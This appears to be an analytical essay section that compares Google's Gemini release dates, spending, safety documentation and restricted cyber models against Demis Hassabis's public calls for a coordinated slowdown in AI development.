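The table shows when outside developers could first use each new version of Google's most capable general-purpose model, even if Google labelled it experimental or a preview. The last column lists new versions of its cheaper general-purpose models. The dates come from Google's developer changelog and, for the last weeks of 2026, from the copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The table omits models built only for images, video, sound, robots or security. It also omits Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google sold through its chatbot from February 2024 but never listed in the changelog.

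| First access | Top-tier model | Days since the previous one | Smaller models released before the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | – | None |
| 9 April 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 118 | 1.5 Flash (10 May), 1.5 Flash-8B (27 August), 2.0 Flash (11 December) |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 302 | 2.0 Flash-Lite (same day) |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 2.5 Flash (17 April), 2.5 Flash-Lite (17 June) |
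| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 238 | 3 Flash (17 December) |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 3.1 Flash-Lite (3 March), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August), 3.8 Flash (2 September) |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 236 | None |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 | 4 Hydrogen (12 November), 4 Neon (18 November) |

Hassabis backed a worldwide pause at Davos on 20 January 2026, published his plan for a standards body on 14 July, and endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace on 12 September. Those dates divide the releases into four periods.

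| Period | Days | Top-tier models | All models | All models per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 to 19 January 2026 | 769 | 5 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 20 January to 13 July 2026 | 175 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 14 July to 11 September 2026 | 60 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 12 September to 5 December 2026 | 85 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |

The intervals between top-tier models alone became somewhat shorter. The four that ended before 20 January average 177 days, and the three that ended after it average 119. The July and September dates divide the intervals the same way, because Google released no top-tier model between them. With either date, the five earlier intervals average 160 days and the two later ones average 132.

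These averages mean very little, because individual intervals range from 28 to 302 days. If the same seven intervals were put in random order, the last three would average 119 days or less one time in five, and the last two would average 132 days or less one time in three.

The change is much clearer when the smaller models are included. Google released eight models in the 145 days from 14 July. At its earlier rate, it would have released two or three. The faster pace was deliberate. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Google announced on its July earnings call that it was moving to release new models and updates on "almost a monthly cadence". Aragon interpreted this as a response to OpenAI and Anthropic. The call came eight days after Hassabis published a plan that included a way to coordinate a slowdown. In September, Google described Gemini 3.8 Flash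 as its third Flash release in six weeks, according to tbreak (2026).

### Why release dates are weak evidence

Version numbers are partly a marketing choice. In May and June 2025, Google released two updates of Gemini 2.5 Pro without changing the number, though it called each "a new version of our most powerful model". In the summer of 2026, it gave new numbers to Flash models released about three weeks apart. If Google had numbered its 2025 updates the same way, the later speed-up would look smaller.

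The gaps between releases also depend on which date one counts. Google first offers most models as previews and later declares some of them "generally available", meaning businesses can rely on them. In the changelog, top-tier models reach that stage in May 2024 (1.5 Pro), June 2025 (2.5 Pro) and October 2026 (Argon), gaps of 390 and 483 days. The changelog has no such entry for 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Someone counting only general-availability dates in the summer of 2026 would have concluded that Google was slowing down.

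More frequent releases need not mean faster progress either. If Google's models improved by 12 points a year on some scale, six releases would add two points each and 18 would add two-thirds of a point each, but customers would have equally good models by the end of the year.

Release dates are an even poorer guide to training. Google began pre-training Gemini 4, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, around 21 July 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Google released Argon to the public 84 days later. In August, FutureSearch had put the chance of a release before mid-March 2027 at 10%, and its middle estimate was June 2027. Google was therefore training a top-tier model at a time when it had gone six months without releasing a new one.

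Release dates could become even less useful if models can become more capable without a new release. In the week of his Davos remark about a pause, Hassabis said that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

### The delays of 2026

Google had planned to release another top-tier model in the middle of the 236 days between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, so that gap is weak evidence of restraint, even though it began a month after Davos. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May and promised it for June. It missed that target and another in mid-July, and Nolan counts three missed deadlines. The changelog never lists a 3.5 Pro. If the model had come out in mid-June, Google would have had two gaps of about four months instead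 of one of nearly eight.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had not given enough priority to coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, its rivals were improving at coding and at agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The engineer said that months pass before a lab notices such a gap, and it then has to catch up. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in both areas and said that 3.5 Pro was in testing.

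Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that half a dozen current and former employees also blamed poor morale. Some linked it to Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use its models, and others to a feeling of always being a step behind. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. Google denied that morale was holding its models back. It said that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted.

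Neither article reports anyone giving safety as a reason for the delay. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race". Google was trying to go faster and failing, so the delay can't count as a slowdown in the sense Hassabis meant. He does not seem to have presented it as one. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in his note to staff on stepping down, he praised the "great progress" on new models and mentioned the unreleased Gemini 4.

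### Capital spending

Alphabet reported capital spending of about $32 billion in 2023, $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. In July 2026, Axios reported that the company was on track to spend $190 billion that year. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investments, had turned negative, largely because of AI.

A company preparing to slow down would be unlikely to spend more than twice as much as the year before. But not all of the money goes into training Gemini. Google's cloud customers also need chips, and its cloud revenue had grown 82%. Labs also plan their hardware years in advance, so Google probably committed some of the $190 billion before Hassabis spoke at Davos.

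But the spending makes it more expensive for Google to stop. Data centres lose value even when idle, and investors who have put up with negative cash flow will want better models or more revenue. A pause in 2027 would probably cost Google more than the same pause would have in 2024.

### Whether AI is already speeding up Google's research

Faster progress would matter more than faster releases, and Google gave two accounts of its progress within about seven weeks. The first, in Argon's safety report, was that AI had not significantly sped up Google's research. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. An internal index of the models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed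 to more computing power and organisational investment.

The second was Kavukcuoglu's remark about recursive self-improvement in a November interview with Stephen Morris of the Financial Times. Al Bayan (2026) ran an Arabic version under a headline that translates as "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves". The News International explains recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems. AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

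Both accounts can be true if improvements are getting harder to find, and the spending figures fit this. Google's investment roughly doubled in a year, while its index kept rising at about the same rate as before. This is weak support, because Google also buys chips for other purposes and a steady rise on an index need not mean that ability is rising steadily.

If the explanation is right, limits on how far AI may improve itself, such as those Amodei proposes, could slow Google down even though its progress has not sped up, because without AI's help that progress might fall below the old rate. Google could still be tempted to call such limits unnecessary because it has found no acceleration.

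The two statements also had different audiences. The framework gives Google a motive to find no acceleration in a safety report. In a newspaper interview, however, the head of a lab that has been behind for most of the year has good reason to describe an impressive new source of progress. Google could settle the matter by publishing the index's monthly values and an estimate of how much AI contributed.

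### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, 48 days after 2.0 Pro, without a safety report. It published a model card about a month later. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August and signed by 63 British parliamentarians, called the model card minimal and said the card had no real detail on outside testing.

The complaint rested on commitments Google made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google had promised to test models for safety before deploying them, to provide "public transparency" about the tests, and to disclose how outsiders such as governments were involved. The signatories wrote that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports,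 and to name the outside testers of each model and say when they tested it.

Google DeepMind told TIME that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This statement, five months after the release, answered one of the signatories' questions but did not explain why the documentation was late.

Google had labelled the March version experimental, but the letter's signatories rejected this as an excuse because anyone on the internet could use the model. They had the better argument, since Google was charging developers for a preview version by 4 April, and it is hard to see why a model ready to be sold would not be ready for a safety report.

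Google has done better since. In November 2025, it published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework, although the model was officially a preview. Argon's safety report includes sections on external testing. By June 2026, even the changelog entries for new image and video models linked to their model cards. The letter may have helped, but Google had published a fuller card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think earlier that August.

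The dispute was about documentation, and publishing the model card sooner would not have slowed the development of Gemini. But Google was in a hurry in the spring of 2025 and did not publish the report on time. That is relevant to promises about slowing, because publishing a report on time is much easier for a lab than holding back a model.

### Models that Google held back

Google has restricted at least two Gemini models because people might misuse them. The clearest case is Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model specialised in finding and fixing security flaws. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the model on 21 July 2026 and said that only governments and trusted partners would get access, through Google's security agent CodeMender. It cited the "dual-use nature of this technology", since a tool that finds flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Google gave no date for a general release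 and did not publish its criteria for choosing partners, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

The other case is Argon, which vetted cyber defenders could use 13 days before the public. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google intended to widen access once it was convinced Argon was robust enough. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get access next, but that there was no date yet for a general launch.

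Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* makes this kind of head start a standing arrangement. It gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models so that they can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. The policy is sensible, and Google can carry it out without waiting for its rivals. How much it helps depends on the length of the head start, because a hospital may take months to install a fix for a known flaw.

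Neither case amounts to slowing AI development. Google built Flash Cyber on top of a Flash model that was already on sale, so restricting it did not delay the main series. Argon's 13 days were about 6% of the interval since the previous top-tier model, and no one has reported that caution explains the rest. When Google released Argon to everyone, Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the company as trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Four weeks later Google released Carbon, which it called its most capable reasoning model. On 1 December, 49 days after Argon's public release, Google announced that Carbon would replace it.

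### Whether the releases contradict the statements

Hassabis never promised that Google would slow down on its own, so Google could release models at any pace without breaking his word. A critic could still argue that a company whose leaders want AI to slow down should not be releasing models faster than ever.

This defence is correct, but it also means the releases can't show whether Google is sincere, because even a lab that wants a joint slowdown is likely to keep releasing models while its rivals race.

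The decision to move to nearly monthly releases is harder to reconcile with what Hassabis had said, because a lab that refuses to slow down alone does not have to speed up. In January he told the Davos audience that it would be better for the world if AGI took longer. Six months later, while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google told investors that it would release models more often.

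Google's best excuse for its releases is that it was behind other labs. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan in August that Google's strongest released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Releasing a model that is worse than several others does not advance the frontier, though it may push the leading labs to hurry. The excuse is weaker for Gemini 4, which Google built to compete at the frontier.

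By 12 September, three of Google's main rivals were at least saying that they wanted a slower pace, so Google's behaviour after that date should be a better test. Google released four models in the following 12 weeks. Its rivals also kept releasing models. Schenck noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both came out within a few days of the Argon announcement.

It is also too early for this test to show much. Google was training Gemini 4 well before Amodei published his essay. A model that Google began pre-training on 12 September would have come out on 5 December if it took as long as Argon to reach public release. Release dates up to then therefore can't show whether Google has started training new models more slowly since its rivals changed their position. Release dates from the first half of 2027 will be more useful, especially if Google discloses when it began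 training each model.

Until then, Kavukcuoglu's stated aims are probably a better guide to what Google will do than its release dates. According to Al Bayan's report of his Financial Times interview, he called leading in AI the company's "top priority". Google could keep that priority and still join a slowdown that applied equally to its rivals, but it would have little reason to slow down first.
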